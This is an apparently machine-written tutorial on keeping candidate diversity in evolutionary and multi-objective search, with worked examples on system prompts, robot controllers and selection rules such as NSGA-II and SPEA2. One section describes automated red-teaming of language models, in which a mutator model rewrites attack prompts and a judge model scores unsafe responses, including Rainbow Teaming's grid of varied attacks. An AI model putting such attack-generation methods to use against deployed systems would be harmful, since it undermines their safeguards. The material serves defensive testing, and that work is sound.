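# Keeping a diverse set of candidates in evolutionary search for AI red-teaming and policy search

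## How population search works and what it means for candidates to differ

Evolutionary search is a family of optimisation methods that work on many candidate solutions at once. A program scores the candidates, makes altered copies of some of them, scores the copies, keeps some of the candidates and repeats the process. It needs only the scores, not an explanation of how they arise, so people use it when they can test an answer but can't specify in advance what a good one looks like. In work on AI systems, the candidates may be attack prompts against a language model, test scenarios for a robot, the weights of a controller, or an assistant's instructions.

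Most of these uses require a set of candidates that differ from one another, not just one very good candidate. Left alone, an evolutionary search tends to fill up with near copies of a single solution. Researchers have devised many rules to prevent this, but the rules use different definitions of what makes two candidates different.

### One generation

The *population* is the group of candidates that a search currently uses to produce new ones. Each round, called a generation, has four steps: evaluate the candidates, choose parents, vary them, and decide which candidates survive.

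*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) ran this loop on a language model. Its 32 candidates were adapters, small sets of extra weights that change the behaviour of a model whose own weights stay fixed. In each generation, all 32 adapted models answered the same 256 prompts, so that none had an easier set. Other models scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a fixed set of 100 questions gave a score for honesty. To choose a parent, the program drew two candidates and took the better one. This favours good candidates, but a weaker one can still be chosen if the other candidate drawn is worse. The program then added random noise to the parent's weights (mutation), and in 30% of cases it also blended the weights of two parents (crossover).

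Random noise would turn a written prompt into gibberish, so a language model, called the *mutator*, usually varies the text instead. In *Survival of the Safest* (Sinha, Cui and colleagues, 2024), the mutator could reword a prompt while keeping its meaning, use a prompt's past mistakes to write a corrected version, or merge two prompts into one.

*Topic Modelling Black Box Optimization* (2025) describes the two classical rules for deciding which candidates survive when μ parents produce λ offspring. The (μ, λ) rule discards the parents and selects only from the offspring. The (μ + λ) rule selects from parents and offspring together, so the search cannot lose the best candidate it has found, at least when there is a single reliable score to rank by.

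Many searches also keep an *archive*, a stored set of candidates that is updated by a fixed rule each time a new candidate arrives. *Impact of diversity on bounded archives for multi-objective local search* (2026) calls an archive passive if it only stores solutions and active if it guides the search. In EvoPref, selection acts only on the population, but a separate archive stores good adapters that the population has since lost. This archive is active because it offers those adapters as partners for crossover. *Multi-Objective Archiving* (Li, López-Ibáñez and Yao, 2023) treats the population itself as an archive, because the survival step also compares new candidates with existing ones and decides which to discard. In MAP-Elites, the standard algorithm for collecting good candidates of many kinds, the archive is also the population.

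### Objectives and Pareto dominance

An *objective* is a number that the search should maximize or minimize. With a single objective, it is clear which of two candidates is better, but a problem may have several objectives that conflict.

In this invented example, a company needs a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation with its assistant. It scores four candidate prompts on helpfulness (the share of ordinary requests that the assistant answers well) and refusal (the share of harmful requests that it declines). Higher is better on both.

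| Prompt | Helpfulness | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.75 |

One candidate *dominates* another, in the sense named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. With objectives $f_1, \dots, f_m$ to be maximised, $x$ dominates $y$ when

$$f_i(x) \ge f_i(y) \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad f_j(x) > f_j(y) \text{ for some } j.$$

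Prompt B dominates prompt D because it is more helpful and refuses more of the harmful requests. This is the only pair in the table in which one prompt dominates the other. Moving from A to B lowers helpfulness by 0.10 and raises refusal by 0.20, so neither prompt ranks above the other until someone decides how much weight to give refusal relative to helpfulness.

The *Pareto front* consists of the objective values of all candidates that no possible candidate dominates. The candidates themselves form the Pareto set, a distinction that *MOPrompt* (2025) draws for prompts. A, B and C are undominated among the four prompts the company tried, but if an untried prompt would score 0.85 on both objectives, it would dominate B, and B would not be on the front. A real front can also contain far too many points to store, so the search usually returns a small approximation of the front and a person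 picks one solution from it, as Li and colleagues describe.

The prompts that Sinha and colleagues evolved look much like the invented ones. They scored each prompt on task accuracy and on security, the share of 150 risky test inputs that drew a safe response. For a spelling task, their five top-ranked prompts run from 0.61 accuracy with 0.933 security to 0.69 accuracy with 0.793 security. None of the first four dominates another. The fourth dominates the fifth because they tie on accuracy and the fourth has higher security, 0.800 against 0.793, a difference of one response in 150. On a sentiment task, the same method found no trade-off among its top five prompts, because the first, with 0.93 accuracy and 1.00 security, dominates the other four.

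Whether two objectives conflict is an empirical question. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) tested it for coding agents in *Harmony Harness*. They evolved the *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around a language model, and scored it on whether the agent's programs worked and whether they withstood known exploits. On their benchmarks, better harnesses often raised both scores, although a harness can raise one at the expense of the other, for instance by relaxing a check that rejects doubtful code.

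Dominance also needs enough candidates to compare. *MAGE* (2026) compares prompts by accuracy, length and a safety score. It reports that with three new prompts per round, the accuracies were too close together for dominance to exert much selection pressure, but with five the comparison became informative.

A candidate can be undominated without being good. A prompt that makes the assistant refuse everything scores 0 on helpfulness and 1.00 on refusal, and none of the four prompts in the table dominates it. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) keeps a system that refuses everything from earning a full safety score by basing half the score on refusing unsafe requests and half on helping with matching benign ones. Such a system gets 0.5, the same as one that refuses nothing.

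### Different trade-offs, different behaviours

Now suppose that prompts A, B and C are identical except for one line, which sets how suspicious a request must look before the assistant declines. All three decline with the same stock sentence. A declines rarely, C declines often, and B falls in between. Together they cover a wide range of the trade-off between helpfulness and refusal, but they all use the same idea with different thresholds.

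Under prompt D, the assistant instead asks what the user intends before it decides. B and D therefore behave differently, but only B offers a trade-off worth considering, since it beats D on both scores. If a later version of D matched B on both scores, the two would share a point in objective space and still treat their users quite differently.

Candidates can differ in how they trade off the objectives, or in their behaviour, which the objectives may not measure at all. To capture behaviour, a search needs a second kind of measurement, called a *descriptor*. In *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) write that the descriptor typically describes how a solution solves the problem, while the quality score (or fitness) measures how well it does so. For a six-legged robot, the descriptor might be the spot the robot reaches, and the search then looks for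 a good gait for reaching each nearby spot. A search for many candidates that are each good and that behave differently is called *quality-diversity search*.

A rule that keeps only undominated candidates deletes D, the only alternative approach in the set, while a rule that keeps the best candidate of each behaviour retains it. D may be worth keeping even if nobody would deploy it as it stands. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues point out that gait parameters that make a robot turn right are useless for walking forward, but may be an intermediate step towards parameters that make it walk forward. Similarly, a prompt with a good idea but clumsy wording could be a step towards a better prompt.

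It is less settled how often candidates that balance the objectives differently also behave differently. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (2023) suggests that they probably do, so that a search over several objectives produces varied behaviour as a by-product. Yu and colleagues are more cautious. Their system stores the best harness found for each weighting of functionality and security, but they warn that these harnesses may still act alike, either because the objectives rise and fall together or because the language model's edits are small and local.

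How much candidates differ probably depends largely on what the variation step can change. A mutator that mostly adjusts a threshold will produce a front of near-identical prompts like A, B and C. If the mutator can rewrite an agent's whole control flow, a different trade-off is more likely to come from a different design.

Yu and colleagues found that comparing candidates' text is a poor way to judge how differently harnesses behave. Distance between two harnesses' code was essentially uncorrelated with distance between their scores. Two code repositories can be organised very differently and do nearly the same thing, while a small change to one rule can alter behaviour a great deal. Scores are only an indirect sign of behaviour, so the lack of correlation does not settle how well code distance would track a proper behaviour descriptor.

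A search can also pursue both kinds of difference at once. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (Janmohamed and Cully, 2025) describes methods that keep a separate Pareto front for each kind of behaviour. In the example, D would survive as the only candidate of its kind, and A, B and C would survive as different trade-offs within theirs. EvoPref's archive, by contrast, sorts adapters only by their three scores, so it can preserve many trade-offs but cannot distinguish two adapters that earn similar scores in different ways.

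### Red-teaming

*Red-teaming* is testing a system by looking for inputs that make it fail. For a language model, the failure may be an unsafe answer or a plainly wrong one. Automated red-teaming needs a *target* (the model under test), a *mutator* that rewrites attack prompts, and a *judge* (usually another model) that scores the target's responses.

In red-teaming, there may be only one objective, how unsafe the response is, and then there are no trade-offs between objectives to spread candidates across. The tester needs variety in the attacks and in the failures they cause. A hundred successful prompts that all use the same trick give a perfect success rate but are evidence of only one weakness. A developer who fixes that weakness may conclude that the model is safe, even though the search never covered other kinds of attack.

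*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that fills a grid with different kinds of attacks. The paper argues for optimising for diversity directly because a narrow set of attacks leaves other vulnerabilities undiscovered. It adds that a model trained on its own failures needs varied examples to resist varied attacks. Variety can also help the search, because an attack that works for one category of harm may need only a small change to work for another.

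This reasoning also applies outside language. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) used quality-diversity methods to look for weaknesses in trained agents that play a football video game, where the input that makes an agent fail is a situation on the pitch.

### Policy search

In this field, a *policy* is a rule that determines what an AI system does in each situation, not a government policy or a company's terms of use. A policy can be network weights, a prompt or a program, and *policy search* is the search for good ones. The adapters in EvoPref and the four prompts in the table are all policies.

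In robotics, the candidate is often a controller. *Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization through Diverse Quality Species* (2023) measures a policy's quality by its total reward, and gives the agent's final position and the proportion of time a robot's feet touch the ground as possible descriptors. Two controllers can cover the same distance, one by hopping and the other by shuffling. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues list damage recovery among the uses of collections of varied controllers, since a robot with many stored gaits can try another within minutes if a leg breaks.

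A designer also has to choose between trade-offs, and can do so before or after the search. Mukherjee and Tanjim choose beforehand. Their search ranks harnesses by a single sum in which safety counts as much as accuracy, and using 1,000 fewer tokens of text counts as much as one percentage point of accuracy. This is convenient if the weights are right, but a designer often cannot know the right weights without seeing which trade-offs are available. For example, a designer cannot judge whether to give up 0.10 of helpfulness for 0.20 more refusal until a search has shown that this is the trade-off.

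At the end of the run, Yu and colleagues choose the harness whose lower score is highest. Applied to the table, this rule selects prompt B, which has 0.80 on both scores. A company whose assistant talks to children might choose C instead.

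## Why a search settles on one trade-off

A company can choose between prompts A, B and C at the end of a search only if the search has kept all three, which it usually won't do unless it is designed to. Selection fills the population with copies of the highest-scoring candidate. Random copying removes candidates even when none is better than another. A search that combines the objectives into one weighted sum cannot find some trade-offs, even if it optimizes that sum perfectly.

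### Takeover by the best candidate

Suppose one candidate in a population of 100 scores higher than the rest. The program fills each place in the next generation by *binary tournament*, the rule EvoPref used to choose parents. It draws two candidates at random, possibly the same one twice, and copies the better one. The example has no mutation yet, so only selection changes the population.

A place goes to an inferior candidate only if both draws are inferior. If the best candidate has a share $p$ of the population, this happens with probability $(1-p)^2$, so its expected share in the next generation is

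$$p' = 1-(1-p)^2.$$

The share of inferior candidates starts at 0.99 and is squared every generation, so after $t$ generations it is $0.99^{2^t}$. The best candidate's share is below 8% after three generations, but it reaches 72% after seven, 92% after eight and 99.4% after nine.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg and Deb define takeover time as the time a single copy of the best candidate needs to fill all but one of the $n$ places in a population. For binary tournaments, they approximate it as $\log_2 n + \log_2(\ln n)$ generations. This gives about 8.8 generations for a population of 100 and 16.5 for a population of 10,000, so the time less than doubles when the population grows a hundredfold. Increasing the tournament size from two to four candidates halves the takeover time.

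These figures assume that every generation matches the average outcome, but a single copy of the best candidate can be lost by chance. Filling 100 places takes 200 draws, and with probability $0.99^{200}$, about 13%, none of them picks the best candidate. The runner-up then takes over instead, so the population still ends up uniform. A search can prevent this loss by deleting only its worst members, but that speeds up takeover. Goldberg and Deb analysed Genitor, which adds one child at a time and deletes the worst candidate. With strong ranking, the number of copies of the best candidate in Genitor initially grows by a factor of about 7.4 for each population's worth of children created, compared with 2 under binary tournaments.

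The outcome of a tournament depends only on which candidate scores higher, not on how much higher. Suppose the company ranks its four prompts by the plain sum of helpfulness and refusal. B scores 1.60, C 1.55, A 1.50 and D 1.45. If each prompt starts with a quarter of the population, B's expected share is 44% after one generation, 68% after two, 90% after three and 99% after four. B would spread no faster if it led C by 0.5 instead of 0.05, and it spreads this fast even if the 0.05 is measurement error.

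Mutation slows this down but doesn't reverse it. Once B has taken over, every mutant is an altered copy of B. Goldberg and Deb therefore treat the takeover time as a rough estimate of how long a search can run before it explores mainly by mutation. Attack generators trained by reinforcement learning can narrow in a similar way, though training updates a single model instead of copying candidates.

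### Loss by chance

An obvious fix is to stop ranking undominated candidates against each other. *An Overview of Evolutionary Algorithms in Multiobjective Optimization* (Fonseca and Fleming, 1995) describes Goldberg's 1989 proposal to give them all the same chance to reproduce. A, B and C would then tie, and selection would no longer favour B.

But Fonseca and Fleming warn that a finite population with several equally good optima tends to converge to only one of them, because of random errors in selection. This is called *genetic drift*, a term from biology. *Fitness Uniform Optimization* treats drift and selection that favours the best as the two major causes of lost diversity. It notes that without enough mutation, a population converges on a single solution even under no selection pressure.

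A short calculation gives the speed. Assume that $N$ candidates are all equally good and that each member of the next generation copies a parent drawn at random, which is how *Fitness landscapes and evolution* models a population when all variants have the same fitness. Let $H$ be the probability that two members of the population differ. In the next generation, two members copy the same parent with probability $1/N$, and then they are identical. Otherwise they copy two separate parents, which differ with probability $H$. So

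$$H' = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)H.$$

For $N=100$, the factor after 100 generations is $0.99^{100}$, which leaves about 37% of the original probability. After 200 generations, about 13% is left. A population of 32, the size EvoPref used, would keep only 4% after 100 generations. Biologists call a version of $H$ heterozygosity, and *Genetic drift in range expansions is very sensitive to density feedback* (2019) describes the same exponential decay in well-mixed populations. The formula gives an average over many runs. Within one run, trade-offs disappear one after another, and copying cannot bring any back. If A, B and C start with equal shares, each is equally likely to be the survivor.

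Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025) measured drift directly in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*. They gave every candidate, a string of 100 random bits, the same score, and applied selection without mutation or crossover until all the strings were identical. Under roulette-wheel selection, which draws each parent independently, this took an average of 205 generations for 100 strings, 394 for 200 and 818 for 400. Doubling the population roughly doubled this time, whereas under selection pressure it adds little more than one generation.

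The way a program draws its parents affects how quickly its population becomes uniform. Stochastic universal sampling uses one random number to place evenly spaced markers along the list of candidates, and when all scores are equal, every candidate gets exactly one copy. Gulayeva and colleagues ran this sampling with equal scores, and no population had become uniform when they stopped the runs after 100,000 generations. That result depends on exact ties. When they combined the same sampling with a steep ranking, which places tied candidates in an arbitrary order and rewards those at the top, a population of 300 became uniform after an average of 36 generations, although no candidate was better than any other. Fonseca and Fleming used stochastic universal sampling in their own algorithm and averaged the fitness of candidates with the same Pareto rank, but they still added a mechanism to spread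 the population out.

Mutation works against drift, and the two eventually balance. Lengler, Opris and Sudholt (2023), in *Analysing Equilibrium States for Population Diversity*, proved where the balance lies for a search that creates one child at a time on a flat landscape, meaning one where all candidates score the same. With $\mu$ candidates of $n$ bits each and mutations that flip $\chi$ bits on average, two randomly drawn members differ at equilibrium in about

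$$\frac{(\mu-1)\,\chi\, n}{2(\mu-1)\,\chi+n}$$

bits. For 100 candidates of 1,000 bits and one flipped bit per mutation, this is 83 bits, whereas two random strings differ in 500. Common forms of crossover leave the expected value unchanged, since they reshuffle differences without creating any. Lengler and colleagues suspect that most natural problems allow even less variety than a flat landscape, because selection favours candidates that share good features, but they expect exceptions and have not proved it.

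### Trade-offs that no weighting finds

Many searches give each objective a weight and maximise the total, as Mukherjee and Tanjim's harness search does. Selection then acts on the total as it would on any other score. A further problem remains even if the search finds the best total every time.

Suppose three candidates score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives, where higher is better. None dominates another, so if these are the only possible candidates, all three are Pareto-optimal. With a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 on the first objective and $1-w$ on the second, their weighted totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so the third candidate never has the highest total.

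On a graph, points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and maximising the total moves that line outward to the last attainable point. The segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5), and the third candidate lies behind it, so under any weighting at least one of the other two has a higher total. *ParetoChat* (2026) gives the standard terms, calling a Pareto-optimal point *supported* if some weighting selects it and *unsupported* if none does.

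*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) sets out a two-part general result. First, if all weights are positive, any candidate with the best weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. Second, each Pareto-optimal candidate has the best weighted sum, possibly tied with others, under some choice of weights if the region made up of all attainable points and every point that is no better than one of them is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. If the region is not convex, weighted sums may miss parts of the front. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) identifies the unreachable points as those with no supporting hyperplane, which for two objectives means that no straight line through the point leaves the whole attainable region on one side. If the front caves in along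 its entire length, weighted sums return only its two ends, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains.

The company's prompts happen to avoid this problem, since B has the best total whenever the weight on helpfulness is between 0.43 and 0.67. But if B's refusal score were 0.70 instead of 0.80, B would still be undominated, yet it would not have the best total under any weighting. There is no reason to expect every undominated prompt in a finite set to have the best total under some weighting.

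Trying many weights does not help, because the argument holds for every weight. In the three-candidate example, the winner is (0, 1) until $w$ reaches 0.5 and (1, 0) afterwards, so a thousand runs with different weights would return only those two candidates. Even where weighting can reach the whole front, evenly spaced weights often give unevenly spaced solutions, as *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) points out for controllers. With the company's original prompts, for example, weights on helpfulness of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 return C twice, B once and A twice.

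Researchers disagree about how often dents matter in practice. Mitchell and Sastry reported that dents caused no trouble in their numerical experiments on control, and suggested using neighbouring weights to bound the error where the front has one. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) argues that such bounds can be very inaccurate because fronts in optimal control frequently have breaks.

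Letting the weights change during a run doesn't solve the problem either. Schaffer's 1985 Vector Evaluated Genetic Algorithm selected a fraction of each new generation by each objective separately, then shuffled the fractions together. Fonseca and Fleming explain that this amounts to a weighted sum in which an objective's weight falls as more candidates do well on it. In some cases the algorithm kept different kinds of candidates for many more generations than fixed weights would have. But on fronts that curve inward, its population tended to split into specialists, each strong on one objective, and the compromises between them disappeared.

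Fonseca and Fleming show that a non-linear rescaling of the objectives can remove a dent in the front. If the company takes the square root of every score, the three candidates become (1, 0), (0, 1) and roughly (0.63, 0.63), and equal weights now select the third, with a total of 1.26 against 1 for each of the others. Square roots preserve order, so they don't change which candidates dominate which. Whether a weighted sum can find a candidate therefore depends partly on the units of measurement. But it is difficult to choose a suitable rescaling before anyone knows the shape of the front. Other non-linear rules also reach the third candidate. For example, Yu and colleagues end their search by taking the candidate whose lower score is highest. But if such a rule guides selection throughout the run, candidates are again ranked by a single score, and the candidate with the highest score takes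 over.

### What disappears with the other candidates

When only one trade-off is left, the decision-maker has no alternatives to choose from. Fonseca and Fleming note that if the result proves unacceptable, because the formula left something out or the weights were wrong, the search may have to run again. Suppose the company gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7, received A, and then learned that its assistant must refuse at least 75% of harmful requests. A refuses 60%. A hundred variants of A probably won't help, but a stored copy of B would solve the problem immediately.

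A search that keeps only its best candidate can lose the starting points it needs to find better ones. Pierrot, Flajolet and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization* with a simulated robot that earns reward for running forward as fast as possible. If the robot simply follows the reward, it runs into a trap, where no small change to its policy earns more. There is a way around, but the policies that lead there look worse at first. Their method keeps a collection of policies with different behaviours and improves both reward and variety. They report that it found collections of good policies on tasks of this kind, where standard policy-gradient methods, which adjust one policy in the direction of higher reward, struggled to find even one. This is good evidence that variety helps when following the reward leads to a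 dead end, but weaker evidence about trade-offs, because the policies differ in where the robot goes and not in how they balance several objectives. A prompt search that only rewrites its current best prompt runs a similar risk of getting stuck.

Fast takeover also discards useful parts of candidates. Goldberg and Deb describe how a feature that contributes little to the score can spread to every candidate only because it occurred alongside a feature that contributes a lot. The better alternative is then lost, and the search must wait for mutation to recreate it. The wait is reasonable for a small feature but grows exponentially with the number of elements that must change together.

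Recombination is affected most directly, since crossing two near copies produces a third. Theorists have measured how large this effect can be on a test problem called Jump. A candidate is a string of $n$ bits, and its score rises with the number of ones until only $k$ zeros are left. Strings with fewer zeros score badly, except for the string of all ones, which is the optimum. A search therefore reaches strings with $k$ zeros easily, but then has to cross a gap of low-scoring strings to reach the optimum.

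Mutation alone has to flip exactly those $k$ zeros in one step. Two parents whose zeros are in entirely different places differ in $2k$ positions, and in each of these one parent has a one. Uniform crossover takes each bit from either parent with equal probability, so it picks all $2k$ ones with probability $(1/2)^{2k} = 1/4^k$. Lengler and colleagues cite a theorem by Jansen and Wegener that, given sufficiently diverse candidates, a search with crossover crosses the gap in time $O(4^k)$, at most a constant multiple of $4^k$, while mutation-based operators need $\Omega(n^k)$ trials, at least a constant multiple of $n^k$. For $n=100$ and $k=4$, ignoring the constants, these bounds are 256 for crossover and 100 million for mutation.

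The benefit of crossover depends mainly on having diverse candidates. The original proof, even after a later improvement, showed that enough diversity arises on its own only if crossover is unrealistically rare. For a search that always uses crossover, Dang and colleagues proved a gain of roughly a factor of $n$, although their experiments suggest the real gain is much larger. Adding a mechanism that preserves diversity restores the full benefit.

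Jump is an artificial problem designed so that each parent can supply exactly what the other lacks. Candidates from different parts of a real front may not combine as well. Fonseca and Fleming think that rewarding strength in any objective makes recombination more likely to produce all-round candidates. But this assumes that the objectives are fairly independent, which they expect to be less true near the front. They also warn that candidates with very different trade-offs may have very different internal structures, so only similar candidates could produce workable offspring.

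### When one solution is enough

Even so, a varied population is not worth having in every search. If a company knows how it values its objectives, and this will not change, it needs only the candidate it values most. A weighted sum then gives a single answer without further input from the decision-maker, which Fonseca and Fleming acknowledge as an advantage. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* similarly says that computing the whole front is excessive when the task is to meet a fixed list of constraints.

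If the company values the two objectives by a weighted sum, (0.4, 0.4) is worse than one of the other candidates, and the search loses nothing by missing it. Missing it matters if the company's preferences are not linear. For instance, if the company rejects any prompt that scores below 0.3 on either objective, (0.4, 0.4) is the only acceptable candidate of the three. To justify using weights, the company therefore needs a fixed rate of exchange between the objectives that holds across the whole range of scores, not just a view about which objective is more important.

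The fitness landscape also matters. Goldberg and Deb say that very fast convergence followed by repair through mutation "works fine if the problems are easy", meaning that simple mutation can restore the missing pieces in reasonable time. OneMax, a test problem whose score is the number of ones in a string, has no gap to cross. Lengler and colleagues report that crossover between slightly different candidates still speeds up the search there, but only by a constant factor, far less than on Jump.

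However, maintaining several trade-offs takes evaluations. EvoPref's 32 adapters each answered 256 prompts, so one generation required 8,192 answers before any scoring. If ten separate searches for ten trade-offs shared the budget of one, each would get a tenth of the evaluations. A shared population can do better, because neighbouring trade-offs often have features in common and an improvement to one may carry over to the next. But evaluations used to maintain A and C still can't be used to improve B, and the company won't use the extra variety if it was always going to deploy B.

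A designer can also run a weighted-sum search a few times with different weights to get a rough idea of the available trade-offs. *Gradient Based Biobjective Shape Optimization to Improve Reliability and Cost* (2019) acknowledges that weighted sums miss non-convex parts of the Pareto front, but finds them usually well suited to computing a rough approximation efficiently. The runs cannot rule out a better compromise between the points they return.

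## Selection rules that spread a population over trade-offs

Ranking candidates by Pareto dominance avoids the need to choose weights, but it soon stops distinguishing between candidates. Ishibuchi and Pang (2025) point out in *Optimal Distribution of Solutions for Crowding Distance on Linear Pareto Fronts* that after the early generations, a search usually has more undominated candidates than places in its population. The search then has to delete some of them, and the deletion rule determines whether the survivors cover the Pareto front or cluster in one part of it.

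### Crowding distance

The most widely used rule comes from NSGA-II, the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II, which Deb and colleagues published in 2002. In each generation, $N$ parents produce $N$ children, and the program keeps $N$ of these $2N$ candidates. It first sorts them into layers. The first layer contains every undominated candidate, the second contains those that become undominated once the first layer is removed, and so on. The company's prompts A, B and C would form the first layer, and prompt D the second. The program then keeps whole layers, starting with the first, until it reaches one that doesn't fit in the remaining places.

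From that layer, NSGA-II keeps the candidates with the largest *crowding distance*. For each objective, the program sorts the layer and finds the gap between a candidate's two neighbours, as a share of the layer's full range. The crowding distance is the sum of these gaps:

$$c(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|f_i(x_i^{+})-f_i(x_i^{-})|}{f_i^{\max}-f_i^{\min}}$$

Here $x_i^{-}$ and $x_i^{+}$ are the candidates just before and just after $x$ when the candidates are sorted by objective $i$. A candidate that is first or last in any of these sorted lists gets an infinite distance, which protects the extremes.

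Suppose a search for robot controllers scores candidates on energy use and tracking error, and lower is better on both. It has five undominated candidates and can keep only three.

| Controller | Energy | Error | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | infinite |
| B | 2 | 6 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 |
| D | 8 | 1 | 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 |
| E | 10 | 0 | infinite |

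The original NSGA-II deletes B and C together because they have the two lowest crowding distances. This leaves A, D and E, with no candidate between energy uses of 0 and 8. B and C each have a low distance largely because they are close to each other, so deleting just one would have relieved the crowding.

Kukkonen and Deb proposed in 2006 to delete one candidate at a time and recompute the distances after each deletion. Their method deletes B first. C's neighbours are now A and D, so its distance rises to 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, while D's stays at 1.2. The method then deletes D, leaving A, C and E, which cover the front much better.

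Ishibuchi and Pang compared one-shot deletion with a version that creates and deletes one candidate at a time, using a two-objective test problem whose front is a straight line. They used populations of up to 50 and ran each for 10,000 generations. One-shot deletion spaced the candidates irregularly, while deleting one at a time spaced them evenly except for two identical candidates at each end of the line. Both duplicates can survive indefinitely because one may be at the end of the order for energy and the other at the end of the order for error, which gives both infinite distance.

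Crowding distance measures the gap between a candidate's neighbours, but not where the candidate sits in that gap. If a straight front has one candidate at each end and one in between, the middle one has a crowding distance of 2 wherever it is, even beside an end. Ishibuchi and Pang show that the set with the largest possible minimum crowding distance can consist of pairs of identical candidates. The even spacing in their experiment therefore came from repeated deletion, not from maximising crowding distance.

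### Other rules on the same five controllers

SPEA2 (Zitzler, Laumanns and Thiele, 2001) measures straight-line distances between candidates in objective space. If there are too many undominated candidates, it deletes the one closest to its nearest neighbour, breaking ties by the distance to the second-nearest neighbour, then the third, and so on. It updates the distances after every deletion. Among the five controllers, B and C are the closest pair, 1.41 apart. SPEA2 deletes B because its second-nearest neighbour is 4.47 away, while C's is 5.83 away. D and E are then the closest pair, and SPEA2 deletes D because it is nearer to C than E is. SPEA2 therefore also keeps A, C and E.

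If there are too few undominated candidates to fill the population, SPEA2 adds dominated ones by a separate formula. A candidate's strength is the number of others it dominates, and its raw fitness is the sum of the strengths of the candidates that dominate it, so lower is better. Among the company's prompts, B dominates only D, so B has strength 1 and D has raw fitness 1. To separate candidates with equal raw fitness, SPEA2 adds a density term,

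$$D(x)=\frac{1}{2+\sigma_x^{k}}, \qquad k=\left\lfloor\sqrt{\mu+\lambda}\right\rfloor,$$

where $\sigma_x^{k}$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour among the $\mu$ parents and $\lambda$ children. The term is always below 1, so it can only break ties.

SPEA2 computes this density once and doesn't update it as it discards candidates, which has the same drawback as NSGA-II's one-shot deletion. Dang, Opris and Sudholt (2026) proved in *SPEA2+* how damaging this can be on OneTrapZeroTrap, a test problem whose candidates are strings of $n$ bits. The two objectives count ones and zeros, but the all-ones and all-zeros strings get a bonus that makes both dominate every other string. Once the search has found the all-ones string, it must keep dominated strings with many zeros to reach the all-zeros string. If mutation produces several near copies of such a string, the whole cluster gets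 a poor density score, and SPEA2 can discard all of it in a single generation.

With any constant population size, SPEA2 needs exponential expected time to find both optima. Dang and colleagues' modified version deletes the excess dominated candidates one at a time, using all their distances, and needs only polynomial time. In their experiments with 80 bits and populations of up to 25, SPEA2 found both optima within 512,000 evaluations in fewer than 10% of runs, while NSGA-II, NSGA-III, SMS-EMOA and the modified SPEA2 found both in every run. All these algorithms rejected exact duplicates; otherwise, copies of the first optimum tend to fill a small population. Dang and colleagues also report a bug in the deletion step of SPEA2 in the popular library PyMOO, so its users may not be running SPEA2 as designed.

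SMS-EMOA, an algorithm by Beume, Naujoks and Emmerich, deletes the candidate that adds least to the *hypervolume*, the size of the region that the set dominates, measured from a reference point. *Near-Tight Runtime Guarantees for Many-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) gives the contribution of $x$ to a set $S$ as

$$\Delta(x)=HV(S)-HV(S\setminus\{x\}).$$

With two objectives, a candidate's contribution is the area of a rectangle between it and its neighbours. With the reference point at (20, 20), the contributions of controllers A to E are 20, 4, 5, 8 and 10. Selection removes B first. C's contribution then rises from 5 to 25, because C alone now covers the area it shared with B, so selection removes D next. This again leaves A, C and E.

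The choice of reference point can change this result. If the point is at (11, 11), A contributes only 2 and E only 1, so the plain rule deletes both extremes and keeps B, C and D. The proof for SMS-EMOA in *Illustrating the Efficiency of Popular Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms Using Runtime Analysis* (2024) uses a very distant reference point, which protects the extreme candidates by giving them large contributions.

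Hypervolume is also slow to compute with many objectives. According to *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (Zheng, Gao and Doerr, 2024), the best known method for $s$ candidates and $m$ objectives takes time of order $s^{m/3}$, times logarithmic factors, whereas crowding distance takes time of order $m\,s\log s$. For 1,000 candidates and nine objectives, ignoring constants and the extra logarithmic factors, that is a billion steps against about 90,000. For a population as small as EvoPref's, computing hypervolume takes trivial time compared with producing the model answers.

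Deb and Jain (2014) proposed NSGA-III in *An Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization Algorithm Using Reference-Point-Based Nondominated Sorting Approach, Part I*. It sorts candidates by dominance, like NSGA-II, but the trade-offs it aims to cover are set in advance. It rescales the objectives, places reference points evenly over the possible trade-offs, and draws a line from the ideal point through each reference point. Each candidate belongs to its nearest line, and the program favours lines with few candidates. For the five controllers, three reference points give one line along each axis and one along the diagonal. A and B belong to the line for minimum energy, C to the diagonal, and D and E to the line for minimum error. If each line keeps its closest candidate, A, C and E survive.

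The designer must choose how many reference points to use. The documentation for the MOEA Framework software library, *Class ReferencePointNondominatedSortingPopulation*, gives the number as $\binom{m+p-1}{p}$ for $m$ objectives and $p$ divisions along each edge. Twelve divisions give 91 points for three objectives but 1,820 for five.

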